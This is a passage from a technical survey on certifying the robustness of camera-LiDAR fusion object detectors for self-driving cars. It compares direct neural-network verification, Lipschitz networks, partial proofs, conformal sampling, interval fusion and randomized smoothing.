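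The second method, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights. It reassembles each layer's weights just before use and discards the copy afterwards. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from one GPU, and peak memory on wide networks fell by 34 to 39 per cent. The method also worked on a large CIFAR-100 network and on one of the competition's transformers.

Neither result helps much during branch and bound, where the need is greatest. Most of the memory there goes to the adjustable slopes, because the verifier keeps a separate set for every case it is working on. For the six-layer digit classifier, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes and the weights 1.5 megabytes, so dividing the weights saved nothing, and communication between the GPUs added 4 megabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name dividing the slopes as the next step. Until somebody does that, dividing the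 weights lets a verifier load a wider network but frees almost no memory for extra cases. Other researchers have studied dividing the cases among several GPUs, but each GPU must then store all the weights.

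## Which parts of a fusion system defeat a direct verifier

Huang and colleagues do not certify fusion systems as they stand, citing "complex DNN architectures and fusion rules", but they report no experiment in which a verifier failed. They may well be right, but their phrase covers different kinds of difficulty. Some steps in a detector take a lot of computation to bound, while others involve routine mathematics that today's tools don't support. A verifier also needs a description of the perturbation set, and there may be no formula for the set produced by a car turning in a simulator. We can separate these difficulties by following one frame of the car ahead through a detector.

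### Sorting points into voxels

Detectors such as MVX-Net first assign each LiDAR point to a voxel. The voxel's index along each axis is $\lfloor x/w \rfloor$, the point's position divided by the voxel width and rounded down. This function is constant inside a voxel and jumps at the boundary between voxels.

Moving a point by 2 millimetres can change one of MVX-Net's inputs by nearly 5 centimetres if the point crosses into another cell. MVX-Net uses 20-centimetre cells and builds on VoxelNet, which describes each point partly by its offset from the average position of the points in its cell. If a cell spans 0 to 20 centimetres and holds two points, at 10 and 19.9 centimetres, their average is 14.95 centimetres and the second point's offset is 4.95 centimetres. Moving the second point to 20.1 centimetres puts it in the next cell, which was empty. Each point is then alone in its cell, so both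 offsets are 0.

A verifier can cover the jump by allowing both outcomes, but its bounds then stop improving as the perturbation set shrinks, because the 5-centimetre gap remains until the movement is too small to reach the wall. With a ReLU, a smaller movement does give tighter linear bounds.

A point near a voxel corner can end up in any of eight cells. If 100 points lie near corners and move independently, there are up to $8^{100}$ assignments, about $2 \times 10^{90}$, but this worst case is rather artificial. If points fall evenly across the cells, about 5 per cent lie within 2 millimetres of a wall, and only about four in a million lie that close to a corner. A car with 1,000 points would then have around 50 that could change cell. Nearly all of these could move between only two cells, giving about $2^{50}$, or $10^{15}$, assignments. But if points can move 10 centimetres, every point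 can change cell.

An exact proof is still possible. The verifier can introduce a yes/no variable for each point and each cell that point might reach, 800 variables for the 100 corner points, and require that exactly one of each point's eight variables equals 1. A mixed-integer solver, which handles yes/no variables together with ordinary numbers, can search this problem by branch and bound without listing every assignment, although the worst case remains exponential. A faster method separates the points that certainly belong to a cell from those that possibly do. VoxelNet summarises a cell by the maximum of each feature over its points. Once the verifier has bounded the features, that maximum is at least the maximum over the certain points and at most the maximum over the certain and possible points together. These bounds are often loose.

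The turning car is a much easier case than independent movement, because a single angle moves all the points. A point 2 metres from the axis travels 2.1 metres as the car turns through 60 degrees, and crosses fewer than 20 voxel walls. One hundred such points make fewer than 2,000 crossings in total. Cutting the range of angles at every crossing gives at most 2,000 slices, each with a fixed assignment of points to cells. Verifying each slice separately takes a lot of computing for one scene, but far fewer than $10^{90}$ runs. This assumes that the points turn rigidly with the car, which real LiDAR points don't quite do.

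### Convolutions whose layout depends on the data

After voxelisation, a sparse convolution computes only around occupied cells. If a point may or may not be in a cell, it is uncertain which parts of the next layer exist. A verifier can avoid this problem by using an ordinary dense convolution with a yes/no mask, which computes the same function over the whole grid. The usual range for detecting cars in KITTI, 70.4 by 80 by 4 metres, contains 352 × 400 × 10 = 1,408,000 of MVX-Net's cells. At VoxelNet's 128 numbers per cell, the verifier would have to bound about 180 million values at this stage. A careful implementation would leave out most of these cells, because no point can reach them.

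FocalsConv also creates cells inside the network wherever a predicted importance value passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the bounds on a cell's importance are 0.45 and 0.55. The cell's features may then be absent or present in full, and the verifier must account for both cases in later layers. After two such layers, uncertainty about a single voxel can spread to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 cells. Because the importance depends partly on the image, a changed pixel can create or remove a cell even when the LiDAR points don't move.

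Tool support is a separate problem. Roy, Antony and colleagues explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) that the competition's new query format relies on ONNX, a common file format for trained models, to describe the network. ONNX has no standard operator for sparse convolution, so an engineer would have to rewrite the layer with standard operators and then show that the rewritten network computes the same function as the one in the car.

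### Looking up pixels and mixing the sensors

To attach image features to a LiDAR point, the system projects the point onto the image. The horizontal pixel position is $u = fX/Z + c$, where $X$ is the point's sideways position, $Z$ is its distance ahead, and $f$ and $c$ are camera constants. For KITTI's camera, $f$ is about 720 pixels, so a point 10 metres ahead shifts by one pixel for every 1.4 centimetres it moves sideways. This formula is smooth, and a verifier can bound it well. The feature lookup is harder to bound. If the system reads features from the nearest pixel, they jump when the point crosses a pixel boundary. If it interpolates between pixels, the result is continuous, but the verifier must bound products of uncertain weights and uncertain features.

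The voxel jumps and lookup jumps disappear when only the image may change. The LiDAR points are then constants, so the verifier can compute their cells and pixel positions in advance. This reduces MVX-Net to an image network followed by ordinary layers with a known layout. A guarantee against image noise alone would be far easier to prove for MVX-Net than a joint guarantee, but it would not cover disturbances that affect both sensors. Restricting changes to the image helps less with FocalsConv, because the image helps determine which cells exist.

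Some fusion designs also let the data set the weight of each sensor, through attention or a simpler gate. Take a gate $g$ between 0 and 1 that mixes a camera score $a$ with a LiDAR score $b$:

$$s = g\,a + (1-g)\,b.$$

Suppose a fusion system combines two scores $a$ and $b$ as $s = ga + (1-g)b$, where the weight $g$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If both scores lie between 0.8 and 0.9, so does $s$. Interval arithmetic bounds each product separately and returns a range from 0 to 1.8. Rewriting the formula as $b + g(a-b)$ narrows the range to 0.7 to 1.0, which is still too wide to prove a confidence of at least 0.8. The precision lost in a multiplication therefore depends a good deal on how the formula is written.

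PointNet, an early network for point clouds, has a similar step. Its "T-Nets" compute a matrix from the point cloud and then multiply the points by that matrix. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) presented the verifier 3DCertify and reported that tools of its kind could not bound T-Nets efficiently. About a year later, *3DVerifier* (Mu and colleagues) handled the complete PointNet by giving the multiplication its own linear bounds. This quick progress is a reason for caution about calling any layer unverifiable.

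### Choosing, matching and deleting boxes

A detector such as SECOND must reduce its 70,400 candidate boxes to a short list. Suppose two candidates overlap the car ahead. Box A matches the car exactly and has a score of 0.81. Box B is 1.5 metres too far forward and has a score of 0.80. For a car 4 metres long, B's IoU with the true box is $2.5/5.5 = 0.45$. Non-maximum suppression keeps A and deletes B. If a tiny disturbance changes A's score to 0.804 and B's to 0.806, suppression keeps B and deletes A instead, and the reported box jumps forward by 1.5 metres.

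In the example, the detection property holds but the IoU property fails. The reported confidence falls only from 0.81 to 0.806, because suppression never deletes the highest-scoring box and the maximum of several scores changes without jumps. To prove the detection property, it is enough to show that one particular candidate for the car always scores at least 0.8. To prove the IoU property in general, a verifier has to determine which boxes can have the highest score.

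Suppression is nevertheless a finite set of comparisons, and one can write it down exactly. Let $k_i$ be true if box $i$ survives. Then

$$k_i = (s_i \ge \tau)\ \text{and there is no } j \text{ with } s_j > s_i,\ k_j \text{ true and } \mathrm{IoU}(B_i,B_j) > t,$$

where $\tau$ is the score threshold and $t$ the permitted overlap. Each pair of boxes needs a yes/no variable for which one scores higher and another for whether they overlap too much. One hundred boxes form 4,950 pairs, which a solver might manage. All 70,400 candidates form about 2.5 billion, so the verifier must first discard the boxes whose scores can never reach the threshold.

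The verifier can often avoid the encoding. A candidate for the car cannot win if its highest possible score is below another candidate's lowest possible score. If every remaining candidate keeps an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true car, it doesn't matter which one wins. In the example, B rules out this shortcut. The verifier would instead have to prove that $s_A - s_B$ stays positive, but it does not.

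The matching step in CLOCs adds another discontinuity. When a 3D and a 2D candidate stop overlapping in the image, their pair drops out of the table and its scores no longer reach the fusion network. A verifier has to handle the cases with and without the pair separately. CLOCs compensates by combining the sensors late, so one could bound the two detectors separately and pass the resulting ranges to its small fusion network. This would take little compute, but it would ignore the fact that the same turn of the car changes both detectors' outputs.

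Competition organisers and benchmark designers have tended to avoid such steps. Ladner and colleagues describe a database application in which one network's output determines which of several others runs next. The designers called this switch "inconvenient/unsupported" to verify and trained a single larger network to replace it. Another 2026 benchmark does contain jumps, because its traffic-sign classifiers have layers that replace each number with its sign. Alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and no tool proved any. The lack of proofs is only weak evidence about how well the tools handle jumps, since at most nine properties could have been proved.

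### A list of boxes judged by IoU

An output list of varying length is mostly a bookkeeping problem for a method that works with fixed layers. The number of candidates is fixed before selection, and *ROSAR* (2024), a paper on object detection in sonar images, states its safety properties on the fixed set of proposals from the detector YOLOX. A final list can have a fixed maximum length, with a yes/no value for each slot. The query format of Roy and colleagues gives every input and output a fixed shape, so a point cloud needs the same padding. Unlike its predecessor, this format allows a network to have several inputs, so the image and the point cloud can be declared separately.

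IoU contains a division, which the format doesn't offer, but the requirement has an equivalent without one. With $I$ for the shared volume and $V$ and $V^{*}$ for the volumes of the two boxes,

$$\frac{I}{V+V^{*}-I} \ge \tfrac12 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 3I \ge V + V^{*}.$$

The harder part is bounding IoU tightly. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, solved this for a single upright box in an image. Their verifier computes a range for each of the box's four coordinates, then finds the lowest IoU those ranges permit. They observed that IoU always rises as a coordinate moves towards its true value. The box with the lowest IoU therefore has every coordinate at one end of its range, so the verifier only has to check 16 boxes.

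Suppose the true box is a square of side 4, and the verifier bounds each predicted edge to within 0.4 of the true edge. The worst predicted box is the smallest one, with side 3.2 and an IoU of $10.24/16 = 0.64$, so the property holds. Plain interval arithmetic instead divides the smallest intersection, 10.24, by an upper bound on the union of $16 + 23.04 - 10.24 = 28.8$, which would require the predicted box to be at its largest and its smallest at the same time. This gives a lower bound of 0.36 on the IoU, which is too low to prove the property.

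Cohen and colleagues found the same effect on images used to locate the runway during an aircraft's approach. With noise of 0.0004 per pixel value, the exact calculation certified 97.2 per cent of the boxes and the plain one 25 per cent, from the same coordinate ranges. The work covers one box per image, so it leaves out suppression. The team lists suppression and YOLO detectors as future work.

A car's 3D box also has a heading. The footprints of two rotated boxes can overlap in a polygon with up to eight corners, so the simple rule about coordinates no longer applies directly. *COMMIT* provides a lower bound on IoU for this case, which takes ranges for the seven box parameters as input. Those ranges could come from bound propagation as well as from smoothing.

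### A turn without a formula

For a set of points that turns rigidly, the perturbation set has an exact formula. A point at $(x, y)$ turned by $\theta$ moves to

$$(x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta,\; x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta).$$

3DCertify replaces these curves with straight lines and adds a margin for the error. For a point at distance $r$ from the axis, the error is at most $r(\theta - t)^2/2$, where $\theta$ is the rotation angle and $t$ is the middle of its range, both in radians. With $r$ = 2 metres, this bound is 0.3 millimetres for a range of 2 degrees but 1.1 metres for a range of 120 degrees, so the verifier splits a large rotation into smaller ranges and proves the property for each.

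Lorenz and colleagues could use the formula because they started from complete 3D objects. A LiDAR records only the near side of a car. When the car turns, the beams keep their directions, so they strike different spots on the bodywork, and a beam that hit the edge of the bumper may now miss it and hit the road metres behind. The camera image is harder to model, because turning the car also changes reflections, shadows and which parts of the background are visible. Huang and colleagues work with CARLA, where they can request the sensor data for any angle but have no closed-form expression for how the data depend on the angle.

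The lack of a formula for the simulator is the one obstacle that more computing cannot remove. A simulator that paints the car white at 12.3456 degrees and nowhere else would give the same answers at every other angle as a simulator without this quirk, so no finite number of queries can establish what happens between the tested angles. Verification needs either access to the simulator's code or an assumption about how fast its output can change. Smoothing does not avoid this problem, since *COMMIT* also relies on an assumption to cover the gaps in its grid of angles. The lack of a formula is therefore a poor reason to prefer smoothing to direct verification.

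A model of the sensor can replace the simulator. In the 2026 competition's benchmark with generated images of the vehicle ahead, that model is a neural network, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved 8 of the benchmark's 21 properties and refuted 12. Another option is to use known geometry. *Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) computes formal bounds on 3D position and orientation from a camera image of a target of known shape, and tests the method on synthetic and real data. The method would be harder to apply to a car of unknown make in traffic, because it relies on knowing the target's shape.

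### Proofs for comparable systems

No tool in the 2026 competition proved a property of a multimodal network, so the strongest evidence that direct verification could be feasible comes from single-sensor systems. The table gives results from Lorenz and colleagues for PointNet without T-Nets, from Cohen and colleagues for the runway detector, and from Ladner and colleagues for a small YOLO detector. The parameter counts for the first two are calculated from the layer sizes.

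| System | Parameters | What may change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet, 64 points | 0.8 million | turn of ±60°, in 2° slices | 95.7% proved |
| PointNet, 64 points | 0.8 million | turn of ±3°, in one piece | 93.5% proved |
| PointNet, 1,024 points | 0.8 million | turn of ±3°, in one piece | 37.1% proved |
| Runway detector | 17 million | every pixel value, by 0.0004 | 97.2% proved |
| Runway detector | 17 million | every pixel value, by 0.0008 | 27.8% proved |
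| CCTSDB YOLO detector | 0.1 million | two input values | 11 proved, 28 refuted, of 39 |

The first row is the most impressive because it covers twice the range of angles used for the turning car and involves no random sampling. *TPC* (2022), which certifies point-cloud models by smoothing, describes this verifier as the only earlier method for general semantic transformations. But PointNet takes the points directly, without voxels, and only has to classify the object. Lorenz and colleagues also used only one axis of rotation for the large angles. For turns of ±5 degrees about all three axes, the proved share was 58.7 per cent. The number of slices grows exponentially with the number of axes.

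Adding points sharply reduced the share proved robust, because PointNet takes a maximum over all the points and the bounds on that maximum loosen as their number grows. Training with interval bounds can offset this. When each coordinate could move by about 1 per cent of the object's size, roughly 2 centimetres on a car, 3DCertify proved nothing for a normally trained network with 64 points. After training with interval bounds, it proved 91.4 per cent, while ordinary accuracy fell from 85.7 to 77.6 per cent. For a network trained the same way on 2,048 points, it proved 94.9 per cent. These results provide little evidence about finished detectors that were not trained to be provable, which the smoothing wrapper is meant for.

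The certified disturbances can be very small, as in the runway figures. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, then 0.0008 is about a fifth of the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and at that level the proved share had fallen below a third. Cohen and colleagues also considered the next stage of such a landing system, which crops the image around the detected box and finds the runway's corners. They combined their results with those of Kouvaros and colleagues for the second stage. The first stage kept every box stable up to noise of 0.0002, but the second was fully certified only up to 0.00000001, so the pair is limited to the smaller figure. They call this combination naive. It also ignores that the crop moves when the box does, and a fusion system has more than these two stages.

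Four tools in the 2026 competition decided every property of the YOLO detector in the last row. Only two inputs were free to change, so this is evidence that the tools can handle a detector's operations, but not that they can handle changes across a whole image. The reduced YOLOv2 in the previous section is better evidence that they can handle such changes, although its images are small and its property does not cover suppression.

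### How far "infeasible" is justified

*ROSAR* calls formal verification of detectors the size of YOLOX "in most cases infeasible" with limited resources, because the problem is NP-complete. NP-completeness doesn't determine how hard a particular detector is to verify. Verification takes a lot of computation when the problem is large, and the amount depends on which parts of the input may change. A full KITTI image has 1.4 million values, about nine times as many as the largest input for which a tool in the competition proved a network robust. The images in the *COMMIT* experiments are far smaller.

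The jumps in voxelisation, cell selection and suppression can each be encoded exactly, so they too are a problem of computation. They are more worrying than size alone because they occur in sequence. If a point may change cell, the layout becomes uncertain, which widens the range of every score and leaves more boxes that might have the highest score. We can't tell from the single-sensor results how quickly the bounds would become useless along this chain. Finding out would take an experiment on a complete detector.

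Missing tool support is the easiest obstacle to fix and may currently be the first one an engineer meets. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) reports that none of the leading bound-propagation tools natively supports transposed convolution, a layer that enlarges a feature map. VoxelNet uses this layer to combine feature maps of different sizes. The operation is linear, so adding support for it takes programming but no new theory.

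With present tools, it is reasonable to call a joint guarantee over both sensors "infeasible" for CLOCs, MVX-Net and FocalsConv, but the evidence doesn't establish this for fusion in general. The most promising test would hold MVX-Net's LiDAR data fixed and make small changes to a 64-by-87-pixel image, because this removes the voxel and lookup jumps and needs no simulator. A verifier could then try to prove the detection property on the raw candidates, where suppression doesn't matter. If it failed even there, the result would be experimental support for the claim in *COMMIT*.

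## Choosing between redesign, partial proofs, statistical guarantees and smoothing

Until a verifier can handle a complete fusion detector, an engineer who needs a guarantee must redesign the network to make proofs easy, prove something about only part of the system, accept a statistical guarantee about randomly drawn inputs, or smooth the finished system by adding random noise to its inputs.

### Networks with a built-in limit on change

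A function $s$ is Lipschitz if some constant $L$ limits how fast its output can change:

$$|s(x') - s(x)| \le L\,\lVert x' - x\rVert_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

If we know $L$, one run of the network gives a certificate. For example, the detector converts its raw score for the car ahead into a confidence between 0 and 1. Under the usual conversion, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a raw score of 1.39. If the raw score is 3 and $L = 1$, no change smaller than $3 - 1.39 = 1.61$ can push the confidence below 0.8. This covers the faint haze considered earlier, which is at a distance of 1.3, but not the small sticker, which is at 17.3. With $L = 100$, the certified distance shrinks to 0.016. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that for classifiers, the certified distance is the gap between the two highest scores divided by $\sqrt{2}\,L$.

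Most standard layers have a finite $L$, but finding a useful value for a whole trained network is hard. *LiST* (2026) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound, but usually a very loose one. If each of ten layers can at most double a distance, the product is 1,024, even if no distance is doubled in all ten.

Designers therefore build every layer to have a constant of 1. Orthogonal weight matrices are the natural choice because they preserve distances exactly. Adding a penalty during training pushes the weights towards orthogonality but doesn't quite guarantee it. Computing the weights with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix does guarantee it, as does restricting updates to the set of orthogonal matrices. The network must also learn large gaps between its scores, since small gaps give correct but useless certificates.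 According to *LiST*, fixing $L$ at 1 often makes large gaps harder to achieve because it limits what the network can express.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters. Each block of the network multiplies the features at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of the feature channels by one pixel in various directions, and then multiplies by the inverse matrix. The network uses no attention or convolutions. Shifts replace the convolutions because a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, and such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign.

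On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the largest LipNeXt model classified 57.0 per cent of images correctly. For 41.2 per cent, the answer was both correct and certified, meaning provably stable, for changes up to a distance of 0.14. A second model of the same size, trained for a distance of 1, classified 41.0 per cent correctly and certified 22.4 per cent at that distance, compared with 14.2 per cent for LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network. Progress at the smaller distance is less impressive. BRONet, with 86 million parameters and extra computer-generated training images, certified 40.7 per cent, half a point less than the largest LipNeXt model, which is more than twenty times its size. Size does help within the LipNeXt design, though. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised the certified share at distance 1 from 22.9 to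 30.0 per cent.

These distances are small. In a photograph with 150,528 values, a distance of 1 allows every value to shift by 0.0026, less than the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

All the LipNeXt results concern image classification, and applying the method to fusion would require a new detector. A function with a jump cannot be Lipschitz, whatever its weights, and CLOCs, MVX-Net and FocalsConv all contain jumps. The new detector would have to avoid voxels, perhaps by using a network like PointNet that takes the points directly. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant $L$ either, because it multiplies the input by weights that it computes from the same input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable in size to those of convolutional networks.

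In return, the certificates are deterministic and need so little computation that a car could produce one for every frame while driving. The correct output isn't known on the road, though, so such a certificate would show only that the detector's output is stable. A detector that confidently misses another car would still miss it after any input change within the certified distance.

### Training for larger margins across two sensors

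With two inputs, the guarantee depends on how strongly the decision reacts to each. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, study classifiers in which each input has its own network and a final linear layer adds up the evidence. Let $G$ be the gap between the score of the correct class and that of its closest rival. Let $K_1$ and $K_2$ be the most that this gap can change per unit of change in each input. Any change that overturns the decision in favour of that rival then has a size of at least

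$$\frac{G}{\sqrt{K_1^2 + K_2^2}}.$$

Suppose $G = 2$, with $K_1 = 4$ for the camera and $K_2 = 1$ for the LiDAR. The joint guarantee holds up to a distance of $2/\sqrt{17} \approx 0.49$. An attack on the camera alone needs a distance of at least 0.5, and an attack on the LiDAR alone needs at least 2, so the joint distance depends almost entirely on the camera. Halving $K_1$ raises it to 0.89.

The same reasoning works with a separate budget for each sensor, which avoids drawing a single ball around two inputs with different units. The decision is safe whenever $K_1\epsilon_x + K_2\epsilon_p < G$. With budgets of 0.3 for the image and 0.5 for the point cloud, the left side is 1.7, below the gap of 2.

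Yang and colleagues argue that training tends to favour whichever input is easier to learn from. The other input contributes only a small margin, and if the favoured one is also fragile, attacking it alone is enough to fool the model. To fix this, they first add a term to the training loss that enlarges the smaller margin, then freeze both input networks and adjust the weight of each input to increase the guaranteed distance.

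In tests on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of video clips of human actions with sound, this raised accuracy on undisturbed clips from 64.3 to 75.8 per cent, and under an attack on both inputs from 26.8 to 46.8 per cent. Under a stronger attack on only the sound, the favoured input, accuracy rose from 11.0 to 32.7 per cent.

Those figures measure resistance to particular attacks and are not certified rates. The formula gives a certificate only if upper bounds on $K_1$ and $K_2$ are proved, which Yang and colleagues describe as computationally demanding. Lipschitz networks for the two inputs could supply those bounds. The simple formula also assumes that the network combines the inputs only at the final layer. An appendix extends it to networks that combine them earlier, where a change in either input can affect both margins, but a design with voxel jumps would still have no finite $K_2$.

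### Proving part of the system

The small fusion network in CLOCs is well suited to a partial proof because it takes only four numbers for each pair of candidate detections, and verifiers work well on networks with so few inputs. An engineer could try to prove, for example, that the fused score stays above 0.8 whenever the LiDAR detector's score is at least 0.9, the image detector's score is at least 0.5 and the boxes overlap by at least half. A proof for one pair is enough, because CLOCs keeps the highest score.

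Such a proof holds only if the two detectors stay within those ranges, which nobody has proved. Attempting the proof is still useful for finding design faults, because a counterexample might show that a low camera score can pull down the final score of a box to which the LiDAR detector gave near-certain confidence.

One can also replace the learned fusion step with a rule simple enough to verify by hand. In the classic example, which Keith Marzullo published in 1990, each sensor reports an interval that should contain the true value, and the rule tolerates a limited number of wrong sensors without having to identify them.

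Suppose the car ahead is 10.2 metres away. The LiDAR reports 9.9 to 10.3 metres, a radar reports 10.1 to 10.9, and the camera, which is wrong, reports 11.5 to 13.5. When at most one of the three sensors can be wrong, the rule outputs the smallest interval containing every distance that lies in at least two of the reported intervals, which here is 10.1 to 10.3 metres. The output must contain the true distance because at least two sensors are right and their intervals contain it.

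A wrong sensor can widen the output only within the range that the two correct sensors cover together, here 9.9 to 10.9 metres, because any distance that two sensors share lies in at least one correct interval. For example, if the camera reports 10.7 to 12.7 metres, it overlaps the radar's interval between 10.7 and 10.9, and the output grows to 10.1 to 10.9. This limit requires the third sensor. With only a camera and a LiDAR, the rule would have to keep every distance that either one reports, so a faulty camera could widen the output without limit.

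The proof is complete, but its assumptions are hard for a perception system to meet. Cao and colleagues hid a traffic cone from camera and LiDAR at the same time, which violates the assumption that at most one sensor is wrong. The rule also requires every properly working sensor's interval to contain the true value, and if a neural network produces the interval, this must also be proved. The system must also match the sensors' reports of the same car, and it loses the accuracy that learned fusion gains by combining weak evidence from both sensors.

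### Guarantees about random draws

Conformal methods use a random sample to make a statement about the next draw from the same distribution. For example, suppose an engineer tests $m$ randomly disturbed inputs and the system detects the car in all of them. If more than 0.1 per cent of all possible draws were failures, the chance of $m$ successes would be below $0.999^m$, which is less than 0.1 per cent for $m = 6{,}905$. With that many successes, the engineer can state with 99.9 per cent confidence that the system detects the car in at least 99.9 per cent of draws.

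NNV3's sampling mode applies a similar calculation to a set of outputs. It trains a substitute model to approximate the network, measures the substitute's errors on random inputs, and uses those errors to widen the substitute's output set. Tumlin and colleagues used 9,230 inputs per property to reach 99.9 per cent coverage with 99.9 per cent confidence, which is exactly the number required if one discards the largest error and uses the second largest. On the reduced YOLO detector from the verification competition, the method confirmed three properties in 111 to 132 seconds each. The running time depends on the network's speed, not its internal operations, so the method could also handle voxels and box suppression. But the output set may omit the outputs of some permitted inputs, which a set from bound propagation never does.

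For the turning car, the two kinds of guarantee are

$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\big[s(z) \ge 0.8\big] \ge 0.999 \qquad \text{and} \qquad s(z) \ge 0.8 \ \text{ for every } z,$$

where $z$ is the angle and $D$ is the distribution from which the engineer draws it. Imagine a detector that loses the car between 12.34 and 12.37 degrees and nowhere else. That gap makes up 0.05 per cent of the 60-degree range. If the engineer draws angles evenly, the first statement is true and the second is false. An attacker can choose the bad angle every time.

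The difference is much larger when many values can change independently. If an image has 16,704 values that can each move by up to 1/255, and a score weights them equally, the worst case moves every value in the same harmful direction. Random changes mostly cancel out, so their total effect has a standard deviation 224 times smaller than the worst-case effect. No feasible number of random draws would come close to the worst case. Cao and colleagues found a milder version of this effect with their traffic cone, which random dents rarely hid.

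One advantage of statistical guarantees is that they can cover untested scenes. If an engineer draws whole scenes at random from ordinary traffic, the guarantee extends to the next scene drawn from the same traffic, whereas certificates for 62 scenes apply only to those 62. The guarantee no longer holds if the traffic changes.

Conformal intervals could also serve as inputs to Marzullo's rule, but the benefit of fusion depends heavily on the sensors having independent errors. Suppose each of three sensors has an interval that misses the truth in 1 per cent of draws. If the errors are independent, two or more intervals miss together in 0.03 per cent of draws. If the errors are dependent, that figure can reach 1.5 per cent, which is worse than using a single sensor.

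### Wrapping the finished system in noise

Smoothing also draws random samples, but uses them to estimate how the smoothed system behaves at a single input. The wrapper adds noise to many copies of that input, runs the base system on each, and aggregates the outputs. A theorem then extends the estimate to every input within a certain distance, so the guarantee covers the worst case in that range even if no sample comes near it.

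The smoothing wrapper only needs to feed inputs to the base system and read its outputs, so the system's internals don't matter. Huang and colleagues therefore call their framework "architecture-agnostic". Noise also smooths out the abrupt changes that make verification difficult. Without noise, a LiDAR point that moves from 1 millimetre in front of a voxel wall to 1 millimetre behind it changes cell. With 25 centimetres of noise, the same move raises the share of noisy copies in which the point lands behind the wall only from 49.8 to 50.2 per cent.

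Smoothing has considerable drawbacks. The certificate covers only the smoothed system, so the vehicle has to run the wrapper too, and the base system remains unproved. Huang and colleagues also trained their detectors on noisy data, so their method requires more than adding a wrapper. The guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence, and each scene takes many runs. Their experiments used 1,000 noisy copies for each of 600 small steps of rotation. Hu and colleagues consider even an error rate below 0.1 per cent unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute. That objection has some merit, but more samples can lower the error rate, and a deterministic certificate is of limited use when the network misclassifies 43 per cent of undisturbed images.

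### Which option fits which case

| Option | What it guarantees | What must change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | Every input within a distance | New design, trained from scratch | Lower accuracy |
| Margin training | Nothing until someone proves limits for each input network | Training, with fusion at the last layer | Retraining, then proving the limits |
| Proof of one component | Every input to that component within stated ranges | Nothing | The rest stays unproved |
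| Interval fusion | Output contains the true value if at most one of three sensors is wrong | A third sensor and a simple fusion rule | Loss of learned fusion |
| Conformal sampling | A stated share of random draws, with stated confidence | Nothing | Thousands of runs; can miss the worst case |
| Smoothing | Every input in the set, with stated confidence | A wrapper, and usually training with noise | Many runs, also while driving |

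Smoothing is the only option in the table that fits an existing detector, such as CLOCs or FocalsConv, that must detect the car at every angle of a turn. Smoothing still requires an assumption about how the simulator behaves between the tested angles.

A team that is already designing a new detector has more reason to consider a Lipschitz network, especially if it needs robustness to small changes spread over the whole input. The team could test the same 600 steps of rotation with about 600 runs per scene instead of 600,000, if each certificate extends to the next step. Accuracy would probably be the main obstacle, judging by the LipNeXt figures.

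Conformal sampling is the better choice when the concern is ordinary variation rather than someone choosing the worst case, and the engineer can sample from the conditions in which the car will drive. Interval fusion suits a single critical number, such as the distance to the car ahead, where three sensors with different weaknesses can provide a check alongside the learned detector. Proving one component is worth attempting whenever it is small, because the proof requires no change to the system and can expose a fault before anyone performs 600,000 runs to obtain a certificate.

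## Building the smoothing wrapper and setting the noise for each sensor

Researchers first developed smoothing for classifiers, which return a single label, and the argument is easiest to follow for them. For example, a classifier might look at an image of the road and answer "car" or "no car". The wrapper makes many copies of the image and adds Gaussian noise to each, changing every pixel value by its own random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The base classifier labels each copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the label with the most votes.

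*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) gave the first proven guarantee for such a vote, using a method called PixelDP. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can influence a published statistic, and PixelDP uses the same mathematics to limit how much a small change to an image can influence an average score. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) replaced this bound with the best possible one.

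### Why the vote changes slowly

Let $v$ be the share of noisy copies that the base classifier labels "car", in the limit of infinitely many copies. If someone shifts the image by a distance $d$, all the noisy copies shift with it. When $d$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the copies land in nearly the same places, so most of their labels stay the same.

The worst base classifier for a given shift is one that answers "car" on one side of a flat boundary and "no car" on the other, with the boundary at right angles to the shift. No other classifier with the same initial vote share loses more votes. Only the noise along the direction of the shift matters for this classifier, and that is an ordinary one-dimensional normal variable. The new vote share $v'$ therefore satisfies

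$$v' \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(v) - d/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse function. "Car" keeps its majority while the right-hand side is above one half, which means for every

$$d < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(v).$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$, a vote share of 84.1 per cent gives a certified distance of 0.25. A share of 99 per cent gives 0.58, and 99.9 per cent gives 0.77.

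The formula has no term for the network or the number of pixels, and the theorem uses no information about the base classifier except its vote share. This makes the result general but limits the distance it can certify. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that for any distance larger than the certified one, some base classifier has the same vote share and loses its majority, so a better certificate needs more information about the base system.

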